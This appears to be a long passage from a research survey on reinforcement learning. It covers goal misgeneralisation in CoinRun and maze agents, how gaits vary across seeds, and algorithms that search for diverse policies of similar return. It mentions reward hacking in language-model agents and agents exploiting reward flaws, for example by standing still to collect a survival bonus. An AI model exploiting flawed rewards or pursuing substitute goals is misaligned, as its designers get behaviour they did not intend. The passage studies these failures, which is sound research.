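More recent papers have reused these games. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the boat race among its tests of language-model agents. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the gridworlds to test a method for finding alternatives to a trained network. The method changes the network's weights in small steps, in directions that barely affect its performance, and corrects any drift. In the gridworld, it found a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward. In a separate navigation task, it found a different strategy with a comparable return, which is grade 2 evidence.

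Rahn and colleagues hypothesised that each training run specialises in one family of behaviours. If small steps from a single trained network can lead to very different strategies, these families may be broader than the hypothesis suggests.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even when a reward function is exactly what the designer wants, the training levels may not determine what the agent learns. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. In these levels, a policy that looks for the coin earns the same reward as one that runs to the end.

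The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one.

The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, so something about the network or the training method favoured running right over looking for the coin, even though the reward didn't. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes when they are easier to learn than the intended goal. Training several agents with different seeds therefore doesn't necessarily produce a useful variety of policies, and here it would have produced ten agents with the same flaw.

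Instead of learning to reach the coin, the agents might have learned to run right or to run to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the agent passed through the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which the original levels could not distinguish.

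In another game from the same paper, the agent gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest requires a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect unneeded keys before opening the last chests.

### What a few unusual levels can do

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is surprising because an agent that always ran to the end would lose little reward on average. Suppose it gets 10 points in 98% of levels and always misses the coin in the other 2%. It would average 9.8 points per level, compared with 10 for a perfect coin-seeker. With a margin of 0.5 points, both policies would count as near-optimal.

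*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the levels where a policy does worst. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's own return. The agent that always runs to the end has an average regret of only 0.2, but its regret is 10 on a level where it misses the coin. Training that minimises the largest expected regret would therefore not produce this agent.

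The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly generated levels, although they didn't always find a policy that approximately minimised the largest expected regret. These methods also need training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. If the coin is at the end of every possible training level, running to the end has no regret in any of them.

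### Colour, shape and a thousand retrained agents

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to look for colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler version with small mazes and pure colours, which cut training time per agent from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes and allowed them to train over 1,000 agents.

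They first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. When they tested the agents with a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly favoured the gem, though several showed no preference. When they made the line green, many agents favoured the line, but others still favoured the gem. Most agents still navigated the mazes well.

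The explanation seems to be how computers represent colour. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones, and both methods work equally well in training. But on a black background, a green line is invisible to an agent that uses only the red values, and looks the same as a yellow line to one that uses only the green values.

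To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, so the line was visible only in the image's red values. The agents should all have learned the same thing, but when the researchers tested them with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem. The researchers say they don't know why.

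They also trained 512 agents to find a white line and looked for unusual behaviour. Only one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of getting one like it.

These experiments come close to grade 3. The agents trained on the same task for long enough to converge, but they made different choices when the objects changed. If the designer wanted an agent that finds lines, some of these agents would succeed in the new mazes and others would fail. Unlike in CoinRun, the seed made a large difference. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may have been too simple for the agents to learn any meaningful general rule.

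In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of an agent's earlier training. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, or to reach one object and later another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the original result. One possible reason is that, in the original experiment, the yellow gem matched the yellow line in both its red and green values, while the red line matched it only in red. The training objects in the newer experiments were red, blue or black, so they had no such overlap.

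Brown and Young also found that agents trained on a second goal were still somewhat attracted to the features of their first. Two agents with the same current reward function can therefore behave differently because their past reward functions differed. The behaviour was fairly regular. When the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. But they trained each agent with only one seed, so the general patterns are more trustworthy than the results for any particular agent.

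### Ten ways to drive a fast lap

Researchers can also look for different behaviours on purpose. *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX* (Leon, Riccio and colleagues, 2024) did this in the realistic racing game Gran Turismo 7, training ten policies in a single network with a code to select among them. The policies earned reward for fast laps, plus a bonus for driving differently from the most similar policy in the set. The researchers measured driving style by the car's braking, acceleration, steering, wheel angles and distance from the edges of the track.

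To discourage policies from being different but slow, DUPLEX reduces the bonus for policies that earn much less than a target policy, which trains only on the driving reward. It multiplies the bonus by approximately

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(v/\hat{v} - 0.97)}}$$

where v is the policy's average value on the driving task and $\hat{v}$ is the target policy's. The threshold of 0.97 may look like a guarantee that every policy is at least 97% as good as the target, but the formula is much more lenient. The multiplier is 0.54 for a policy that matches the target, 0.50 at the threshold and still 0.30 for a policy with only 80% of the target's value.

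Leon and colleagues report that DUPLEX found policies that were competitive and clearly different from one another. DOMiNO, an earlier method from Zahavy and colleagues, produced policies that all drove in much the same way, even when the researchers allowed them to earn as little as 1% of the target's value. With the DUPLEX threshold set to zero, the most distinctive policies differed in how they failed to finish the lap. This supports limiting how much reward a policy can give up to be different, at least in this game.

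The Gran Turismo results are grade 2 evidence if we allow a margin for the differences between the policies' lap times. They come from only three training runs, because each took at least seven days, and the lap-time comparison includes only the most competitive agent for each method.

The styles DUPLEX finds also depend on how the researchers measure difference. Leon and colleagues suggest that measuring it by how often a driver collides with other cars would have produced fast drivers ranging from very timid to very aggressive.

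## Walking, running and other motor control

The policies in Gran Turismo control little more than a car's steering, accelerator and brakes. A simulated humanoid can have more than 20 joints, and its policy must control all of them many times a second. Yet rewards for walking and running usually depend only on speed, effort and staying upright, so they do not specify most of the movement.

### Why bodies have so many solutions

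Suppose a robot arm moves in a plane and earns a reward for touching a point with its fingertip. The arm has three joints (shoulder, elbow and wrist), but the point has only two coordinates, so the hand can approach it from a range of directions while the shoulder and elbow adjust. All these postures earn the same reward. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made this surplus of degrees of freedom (independent ways a body can move) a central question in the study of human movement, and researchers still call it Bernstein's problem, or the degrees-of-freedom problem.

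A penalty for effort narrows the choice, because some postures take less force than others. However, it can't separate a movement from its mirror image. Write $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ for a state and an action with left and right swapped. If the body, the ground, the starting positions and the reward are all symmetrical, then for any policy π the mirrored policy

$$\bar{\pi}(\bar{a} \mid \bar{s}) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

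earns exactly the same return. A robot that hops on its left leg has a twin that hops equally well on its right leg, and the difference only starts to matter if one of the legs breaks.

Feet can also touch the ground in different orders. If a quadruped's four feet land one at a time in a repeating cycle, there are six possible orders. If some feet can land together, as diagonal pairs do in a trot, there are 26. Changing from one order to another may require passing through clumsy gaits, so an order that works can easily be a local optimum.

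### The same settings, different gaits

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) trained three simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for joint forces and a few other terms, such as a bonus for the humanoid on every time step it stayed up. No term specified jumping, crouching or any style of running.

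| Body | Degrees of freedom | Powered joints | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker in a flat plane | 9 | 6 | Same skills appeared reliably |
| Quadruped | 12 | 8 | Small |
| Humanoid | 28 | 21 | Significant |

Bernstein's problem would predict this pattern, although the three bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

Some of the differences in behaviour between humanoids coincided with differences in learning speed and final performance, which Heess and colleagues took as a sign of local optima. Other differences in behaviour did not, which suggested alternative strategies. This second group is grade 2 evidence (nearly equal scores but different behaviour), but the paper describes it only in general terms, so it is unclear how close the returns were.

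Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, ran many more seeds, which they could afford because their method was so simple. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the state, a list of numbers, by a matrix M to get the action. In each round, the algorithm draws N random matrices $\delta_k$, tests both $M + \nu\delta_k$ and $M - \nu\delta_k$ in the simulator, and moves M towards whichever did better:

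$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k$$

Here $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the returns from the two tests, ν is the size of the test changes, α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. Every run starts from M = 0, so the seed affects only which changes the algorithm tries and what happens by chance in the simulator.

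Mania and colleagues trained policies for six standard simulated bodies, using 100 random seeds for each. The humanoid learned many different gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. Each policy was only a matrix, so this variety does not depend on the complexity of neural networks.

However, the odd gaits came from seeds that trained more slowly. On one machine, half of the humanoid runs reached an average return of 6,000 within 21 minutes, and three quarters did within 45 minutes. The paper presents the odd gaits as examples of the local optima that keep some runs from reaching high returns. A hopper and an ordinary runner may therefore have had quite different scores, so this is grade 1 evidence, like the humanoid policies that Fu and colleagues found by deliberately searching for diversity.

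The experiment is more convincing as a warning about small samples. Researchers at the time often used only three seeds. If one seed in ten produced a hopper, all three would fail to produce one 73% of the time.

### Standing still for 5,000 points

The humanoid task in this benchmark gives 5 points for every step on which the humanoid has not fallen. As Mania and colleagues point out, a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. Earlier papers had used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. Standing still passes the lower threshold after about 500 steps and finishes about 280 points short of the higher one. A humanoid that stands until the end of the episode and then falls forwards gets slightly more than 5,000. Mania and colleagues therefore used a threshold of 6,000.

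Their best humanoid policies averaged 11,600 points, or 11.6 per step over a full episode. A policy that ran at that pace but fell after 431 steps would also earn about 5,000. So a humanoid that stays in place for the whole episode can have the same return as one that runs fast and then falls.

Neither of these policies is near-optimal, since both earn less than half of what the best ones do. Ties like this are probably much more common at mediocre scores than at the top. The occupancies that earn a given score form a slice of the convex set of all occupancies, and a slice through the middle is usually much larger than one that only touches the edge.

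The bonus also changes which policies training finds. A humanoid that is learning to walk falls often, and each early fall loses much of the bonus. The random search kept producing policies that stood still for the whole episode, so Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation.

Removing a bonus of 5 points for each step before a fall can change the ranking of policies, because a fall ends the episode and policies that stay up longer collect more of the bonus. If every episode had the same length, removing it would lower all returns by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose one policy earns 3 points per step for moving forwards and falls after 100 steps, while another stands still for 1,000 steps. Without the bonus, the first earns 300 points and the second 0. With the bonus, the first earns 800 and the second 5,000.

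Mania and colleagues suggest that the designers probably included the bonus to help partly random policies, which keep moving whatever happens. The policies Mania and colleagues trained were deterministic and could stand perfectly still. A reward function that helps one training method can therefore leave another stuck with a poor policy.

### Changing the reward and changing the gait

Heess and colleagues describe earlier work on locomotion as brittle, because a slight change to the reward can lead to unexpected results. They suggest this may be a kind of overfitting, in which training finds an odd solution that happens to work in one particular setting. If so, more varied training should help by widening the gap in performance between robust and fragile solutions that would otherwise score nearly the same.

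To test this, they trained the walker and the quadruped on either flat ground or hurdles, then changed the friction, the slope, the surface or the strength of the motors. Policies trained on hurdles did notably better in some of these tests. But varied terrain did not eliminate all the alternative behaviors, since the humanoids also trained on obstacle courses and still behaved differently from seed to seed.

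A bigger change to the reward can replace the gait altogether. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation. The usual approach rewards the robot for matching a commanded speed, and it typically produces a trot, which keeps the body moving at a nearly constant speed. Rudin and colleagues instead gave the robot a target 1 to 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The main reward arrived only in the last second, at a rate of

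$$\frac{1}{1 + d^2}$$

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot also paid penalties throughout the episode for collisions, abrupt actions, high joint forces and similar faults, but it was free to choose its own path and gait.

With this reward, the robot learned an asymmetric three-phase gait and moved diagonally, with one corner of its body in front. The extra freedom also let it cross wider gaps. The widest gap it could cross in at least 95% of attempts was 1.2 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to match a commanded speed.

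Discounting also reduced the weight of later penalties, so the robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. To discourage this, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still far from the target.

Every training run also produced a robot with a "random but fixed walking direction". To go another way, the robot turned its body instead of walking sideways or backwards. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum that training falls into very easily. They say it could be a problem if the robot has to walk back and forth repeatedly.

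If ANYmal were perfectly symmetrical from left to right and from front to back, the mirror argument would apply in both directions, and leading with any of the four corners would earn the same return. A robot that could lead with all four would probably earn more, because it would not have to turn as far. Each run may therefore have reached a local optimum with about the same return as the other runs but a lower return than the best possible policy. On this reading the result is grade 2 evidence, but that depends on assuming the robot is symmetrical, because Rudin and colleagues do not report each run's return.

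### Humanoid football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids with 56 degrees of freedom to play two-against-two football. The paper is an earlier version of the one that Fu and colleagues cite.

Liu and colleagues ran three independent experiments, each with a population of 16 players that started with different network weights and training settings. A player got 1 point for winning a match, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw. This appears to be a good test of how differently players can behave under one reward.

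But the match result is too rare and too noisy a signal to learn from directly, so each player trains on a weighted sum of several other rewards:

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{i\ell} \sum_t \gamma_{i\ell}^t \, r_\ell(s_t)\right]$$

The rewards $r_\ell$ include scoring a goal, moving towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Each player i has its own weights α and discount factors γ. It also has its own settings for how strongly training pulls it towards skills such as dribbling and shooting, which other networks had learned in separate drills. Two players in the same population may play differently because they are maximising different rewards.

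The method also limits how different the players can become. It occasionally replaces the weakest player's network with a copy of another player's and changes its settings. All the players also share a low-level controller, which learned from about 1 hour and 45 minutes of human motion capture. The controller restricts them to human-like movements, so a player is unlikely to cross the pitch by spinning.

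Liu and colleagues measured how play changed during training. In the first 24 hours, the players learned to run and to get up after a fall, and both members of a team tended to chase the ball. By the end of training, exactly one teammate was within 2 metres of the ball more than 85% of the time. About 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of those travelled at least 10 metres.

The researchers also set up situations in which passing to a teammate should be a good idea. Early in training, the player with the ball kicked it towards the teammate's side less than half the time, but this later rose to 60%.

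All these comparisons are between weaker and stronger players, so they are grade 1 evidence. They show that players under one match reward can go from crowding around the ball to sharing the work as they improve, but not that two equally strong teams would play in different styles.

None of the rewards directly favours passing or good positioning, yet both improved with training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this coordination comes from the competitive pressure to play well. If so, playing against opponents can narrow the range of behaviours that the reward allows, because a team that crowds around the ball will lose to one that spreads out.

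### Eleven gaits under one reward

Researchers can also choose the gaits themselves and check whether one reward function works for all of them. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) did this in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, using a single policy for 11 gaits of a four-legged robot, from slow walks to gallops.

Each leg has an oscillator whose phase $p_i$ determines where the foot is in its cycle. The phases change according to

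$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = f_i + \sum_k c_{ik}\, A_k \sin(p_k - p_i - g_{ik})$$

where $f_i$ is the leg's own frequency, $A_k$ is the amplitude of leg k's oscillator, $c_{ik}$ is the strength of the coupling between the two legs and $g_{ik}$ is the phase difference that the gait requires. If two legs drift away from the required difference, the sine term speeds one up or slows it down. Setting every $g_{ik}$ to zero makes all four legs move together, in a gait called a pronk. Setting the two diagonal pairs half a cycle apart produces a trot.

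During training, the gait changes at random every few seconds. The policy receives a number identifying the current gait as an input, much like the code z in the methods that store several behaviours in one network. It sets the step length, step frequency, body height and foot clearance to suit the gait and the terrain.

The reward has the same seven terms and weights for all 11 gaits, and none refers to the gait. Matching the commanded speed exactly adds 3 points per second, while each watt of mechanical power subtracts 0.001 points per second. A gait that needs an extra 100 watts so loses only 0.1 points per second, about as much as the robot loses by missing the commanded speed by 0.09 metres per second. Gaits that differ considerably in energy use can therefore receive nearly the same reward.

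Most of the gaits crossed slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground almost every time, but a course of mixed blocks caused more falls and larger differences between gaits. Bellegarda and Ijspeert then compared the gaits' energy use, body rotation and joint acceleration at four speeds and five levels of difficulty on each of seven terrains. Every gait was the best on at least one measure in at least one situation. The trot, which most learned controllers converge to, kept the body steadiest in more than half of the speed and terrain combinations but was the most efficient in only about a quarter. Bounding and galloping gaits generally did better over wide gaps.

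This is grade 2 evidence if the score is success in crossing the terrain. But success rates are coarser than returns, and the reward also penalizes power and body rotation, so the gaits' returns probably differed somewhat.

The experiment shows that this reward permits 11 gaits, but the oscillators imposed them, and ordinary training might still find only one. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert removed the coupling and trained another policy with the same reward and terrains, it took long, slow steps in a pattern similar to one of the gallops. In most situations, the best imposed gait used less energy than this policy did. They also report that a policy that learns to choose gaits and control the legs at the same time typically ends up with a single gait.

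The robot can also walk on its front legs or its hind legs using any of the 11 patterns. But these two-legged modes needed an extra reward for body pitch, and the researchers adapted the speed and stability terms to an upright posture. Four-legged and two-legged walking are therefore solutions to different reward functions.

Bellegarda and Ijspeert froze the policy and trained small networks, each with a different goal, to choose among its gaits. On fairly flat ground, the network for saving power favoured a slow walk, the one for keeping the body steady favoured a trot, and the one for smooth joint movement favoured an amble. Each network beat the other two on its own goal. Training a new network takes minutes, whereas training the gaits takes hours.

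## Searching on purpose for different policies with similar scores

Bellegarda and Ijspeert chose their robot's 11 gaits in advance. When nobody can list the alternatives, an algorithm has to search for them using a measure of how different two policies are. Training then increases this measure in whatever way is easiest, which may not produce the differences researchers wanted, just as maximizing a reward function may not produce the behavior they wanted.

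### Three ways to measure a difference

An action-based measure compares what two policies would do in the same state. In the general form that Fu and colleagues give, it is

$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[\Delta\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

where q is a distribution over states and Δ is a distance between two lists of action probabilities. An occupancy-based measure compares how often the two policies visit each state. A state-distance measure pairs states that one policy visits with states that the other visits, and averages a function g of the distance between them:

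$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s, s')}\left[g\big(\lVert s - s' \rVert\big)\right]$$

Fu and colleagues compared these measures on an empty 5 by 5 grid, where the agent goes from the top left corner to the bottom right. Routes A and B zigzag close to the diagonal, while route C follows the edge. All three are optimal, but most people would say A is more like B than like C.

| Measure | A and B (two zigzags) | A and C (zigzag and edge) |
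|---|---|---|
| Action-based: KL divergence | ∞ | ∞ |
| Action-based: Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Action-based: share of moves on which the policies disagree | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| State distance: positions compared step by step | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| State distance: earth mover's distance | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The KL divergence is infinite whenever one policy does something that the other never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite, but here it reaches its maximum of log 2 whenever two fixed routes differ anywhere, so neither measure distinguishes a small detour from a large one.

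Counting disagreements gives the opposite of the human ranking. A and B cross repeatedly and choose different moves, so they disagree on 8 of 16 moves. A and C disagree only at the start, which counts once for each route, so they disagree on 2 of 16.

The state-distance measures agree with the human ranking. A and B are one diagonal step (√2 squares) apart at four points and together the rest of the time, so their step-by-step distance is √(4 × 2), or about 2.8. The earth mover's distance is the least total distance you would have to move the squares on one route to turn that route into the other.

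Occupancy-based measures fail on a different comparison because they don't account for how far apart squares are. Suppose three routes across a grid each cover nine squares. One runs along an edge, one runs just beside it, and one runs along the far side. The edge route shares only the start and goal with each of the others, so it differs from each in seven ninths of its occupancy. The measures therefore give the same score for the nearby route as for the distant one.

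### The player who does nothing

Action-based diversity measures are more misleading in Google Research Football, a simulator in which a trained team plays against built-in opponents. A player who stands at the back during an attack has no effect on it, whatever actions that player takes. Fu and colleagues point out that two policies can get a high diversity score just because this player acts at random.

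Suppose the old policy makes the idle player press one useless button with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.01. A common action-based score, the cross-entropy, adds −ln p for each action, where p is the probability that the old policy would have taken it. The usual button adds 0.02 and the rare one adds 4.6. A new policy that presses the rare button at each of 100 steps therefore gains about 460 points of diversity without changing the attack.

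Fu and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice by changing it in their own algorithm and training sets of four policies for a corner kick with 11 players on each side. The sets contained an average of 3.0 distinct strategies with a state-distance measure, but only 1.7 with cross-entropy. In another version of the algorithm, adding the players' actions to the state description cut the number from 2.7 to 1.0. With only three attackers, there was little or no difference.

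State distance can make policies look different because of irrelevant features in the state, such as a flickering scoreboard. Fu and colleagues therefore measured it using only the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. When they added an equal number of random values to these inputs, one version of the algorithm still found as many strategies, so it could ignore some irrelevant features. They acknowledge that such features remain a problem in general.

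### All at once or one at a time

Once there is a measure D, the most direct approach is to train M policies together and maximise their total return while keeping every pair at least δ apart:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{M} R(\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi_j, \pi_k) \ge \delta \ \text{ for all } j \ne k$$

Four policies have 6 pairs and ten have 45. All the policies change during training, so each has to stay away from moving targets.

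The alternative is to train one policy at a time. The first maximises the task reward alone. Each later policy maximises the task reward while staying at least δ away from all the earlier policies, which stay fixed. This method is greedy, so an early choice can make later ones worse.

Suppose policies X, Y and Z lie in a line, with a distance of 1 between neighbours. X and Z each earn 10, Y earns 10.1 and every other policy earns nothing. If we need two policies at least 2 apart, joint training finds X and Z, for a total of 20. Iterative training finds Y first, which rules out both X and Z, so the second policy earns nothing and the total is 10.1.

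If the designer halves the required distance to 1, iterative training selects Y and then X, for a total reward of 20.1. Fu and colleagues prove that an iterative set with a threshold of δ/2 always earns at least as much in total as the best joint set with a threshold of δ.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the best N policies in the joint set all earn more than the Nth policy that iterative training found. Iterative training would have chosen one of them instead unless each was within δ/2 of one of the N − 1 policies already chosen. Since there are only N − 1 earlier policies, two of the N policies must be within δ/2 of the same one. Those two are then less than δ apart, which contradicts the requirement that policies in the joint set be at least δ apart.

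The theorem assumes that each round finds the true optimum and that D is a proper distance, so the distance between two policies is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Real training isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, and many popular measures are not proper distances. Cross-entropy, for example, can change when you swap the two policies.

In a simple navigation task, iterative training outperformed joint training by more than the theorem alone would suggest. With four landmarks to reach and four policies, iterative training found 3.5 landmarks on average and joint training found 2.0. With five of each, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2. Fu and colleagues explain that joint training converged only when the agents explored very little. However, iterative training can take longer because its rounds cannot run in parallel.

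Their full algorithm, SIPO, trains policies one at a time. It saves the states that each finished policy visits, and gives the next policy the reward

$$r + \alpha \sum_j \lambda_j\, b_j(s)$$

where $b_j$ is a bonus for being far from the states of finished policy j, α is a fixed scale and $\lambda_j$ is a weight. While the new policy is too close to policy j, $\lambda_j$ rises, up to a limit. Once the policy is far enough away, $\lambda_j$ falls and the task reward matters more. With a fixed weight instead, sets of four policies for the three-attacker task contained only one distinct strategy, and training on two larger football tasks did not converge.

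SIPO has two versions. The RBF version subtracts a similarity score, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to a saved state. With the σ² of 0.02 that Fu and colleagues used, similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 0.2 but only 0.002 at 0.5, so moving further away adds almost no reward. The Wasserstein version trains a second network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to those of earlier policies, with a limit on how steeply the score can change. Its bonus can therefore keep growing with distance.

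### Switching between two rewards

A permanent bonus for being different can pull a policy away from doing the task well. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this with RSPO, an iterative algorithm that uses either the task reward or the diversity reward for each episode. After an episode, it calculates how surprising the agent's actions would be under each finished policy j, and accepts the episode only if

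$$-\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t) \ge \delta$$

holds for all of them. Suppose an episode has ten moves and δ is 10. If the old policy would have made each move with probability 0.9, the sum is about 1 and the algorithm rejects the episode. If each move had a probability of 0.1, the sum is 23 and the algorithm accepts it.

RSPO trains on the task reward as usual in accepted episodes. In rejected ones, it ignores the task reward and rewards actions that the old policy would rarely take. It can also reward the agent for visiting places where a network trained on the old policy's experience predicts the reward badly. Once the new policy produces only accepted episodes, the diversity reward disappears and training continues on the task reward alone. The final policy may still be right at the threshold δ, where training on the task reward would move it back towards the old policy if the constraint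 were removed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a well-chosen δ often helps.

One test of RSPO has four landmarks of different sizes, and the smaller ones give slightly more reward. Of the methods tested, only RSPO learned to reach the smallest landmark. A version of RSPO that added the diversity bonus to every episode, without switching, failed to learn this.

In another game, two agents can eat apples for 2 points or catch a monster together for 5 points each, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points. Repeated ordinary training found only the apple strategy. Over 20 rounds, RSPO also found strategies in which the agents wait for the monster together in a corner or at an edge, and finally the best strategy, in which they chase it together. Without the bonus for badly predicted rewards, RSPO never found the chasing strategy.

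These strategies have different returns, so this is grade 1 evidence (same reward function, unequal scores). But it gives even a designer who wants only one policy a reason to look for different ones, because excluding the easy solution can force training to find a better one.

### Keeping 90% of the reward

SIPO and RSPO maximise reward and treat diversity as a constraint. Zahavy and colleagues do the reverse. They train one policy on the task reward and record its average reward v. They train each later policy to maximise diversity while earning at least 0.9v.

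They describe each policy by its successor features, the average ψ of a list of features φ(s), such as joint positions and velocities, over the states that the policy visits in the long run. If there is one feature for each square of a grid, ψ is simply the policy's occupancy. In the version that worked best for standing, the diversity reward in a state is

$$r_d(s) = \min_k \big(-\psi_k \cdot \phi(s)\big)$$

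This reward is low in states that resemble the typical behaviour of any earlier policy k. The algorithm trains on a weighted average of this reward and the task reward, and shifts weight towards the task reward whenever the policy falls below 90%.

Adding diversity to the reward with a fixed weight cannot reliably select the most diverse behaviour that meets a reward threshold. Suppose policy A earns a task reward of 1 and adds no diversity, while policy B earns 0.8 and adds 1 unit of diversity. The most diverse behaviour that still earns 0.9 uses each policy half the time. If the weight on diversity is below 0.2, the best choice is A alone, and if it is above 0.2, the best choice is B alone. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the weight does not favour the even mixture.

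Zahavy and colleagues trained a simulated dog to stand. Without a diversity reward, the dog learned to stand on four legs every time they repeated the training. With the reward, it learned several ways to stand on three legs. A two-legged walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs apart and while stamping. All but one of the walker's policies for standing and walking met the 90% requirement, so this is reasonable grade 2 evidence (nearly equal scores but different behaviour) if a 10% margin is acceptable.

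In simpler tasks, the algorithm often found mirror-image policies, one moving clockwise and the next anticlockwise, as one would expect from the symmetry argument for left-legged and right-legged hoppers.

Like Fu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues object to a minimum reward, because stable strategies in games with several agents may earn very different rewards. In the monster game, a search that began with the chase and required a similar reward would exclude eating apples, which earns too little. The set of policies should include eating apples if it is meant to cover everything the agents might settle on, but perhaps not if it is meant to provide spare policies for the same job.

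### When the search never finds an alternative

A bonus for behaving differently can only reinforce alternatives that the agent happens to try. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) shows how this limits searches for different ways to handle objects. A walking robot changes its state with every movement, but a cube on a table stays still until the robot touches it. Until then, a measure based on the cube's position stays the same however the arm moves, so it can't guide the search.

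Once the robot has learned one successful push, trying a different one usually lowers its reward for a while. A method that requires near-optimal reward then returns the robot to the push it has already learned.

Braun and colleagues tested DOMiNO, a later method from Zahavy and colleagues, on a robot arm that had to press a button. The diversity measure used the joint angles and the contact forces between the button and each part of the arm, so pressing with a different part should have raised the diversity score. But the five policies from a single run often all used the same part. Which part they used varied between runs because of the random seed, not the diversity objective.

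They first search for whole movements, then train policies. Each candidate movement is a smooth curve defined by a few control points, and the robot follows it without reacting to anything. An evolution strategy changes the control points to find different curves that all do the task. Changing one control point can take the arm around the other side of an obstacle, whereas small random changes to individual actions rarely do.

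The second stage trains policies that can react to what happens. Half of each training batch comes from the best quarter of the recorded movements and half from new experience, and the policies still receive the diversity reward. When Braun and colleagues removed that reward, the policies became alike again despite their varied training data.

Across four tasks with five seeds each, the sets of policies were 1.5 times as diverse as those from the strongest alternative method, with similar task performance and the same total number of simulation steps. The researchers measured diversity with the same hand-picked features used in training, so part of the gain may be specific to those features. The button task is more convincing because a viewer can see which part of the arm presses the button.

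The problem got worse when Braun and colleagues greatly increased the penalty for collisions. Policies trained with DOMiNO stopped touching the button and earned almost nothing, while policies that began from recorded movements still pressed it.

### Equal wins and falling returns

Fu and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, implementing all the methods on the same base algorithm and giving them the same number of simulation steps. On the easier of their two StarCraft maps, two long-range soldiers fight one enemy that can only attack at close range. Two of the four policies that SIPO found there won 100% of their games, and the other two won 99.6%.

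Maps of where the soldiers spent their time show that the policies won from different positions, even though the reward function, training method and win rates were all the same or nearly the same. This is about as clean as grade 2 evidence from trained networks gets.

In the humanoid experiments, Fu and colleagues trained sets of four policies and measured diversity by how much the policies' joint torques differed, which they had excluded from SIPO's own diversity measure.

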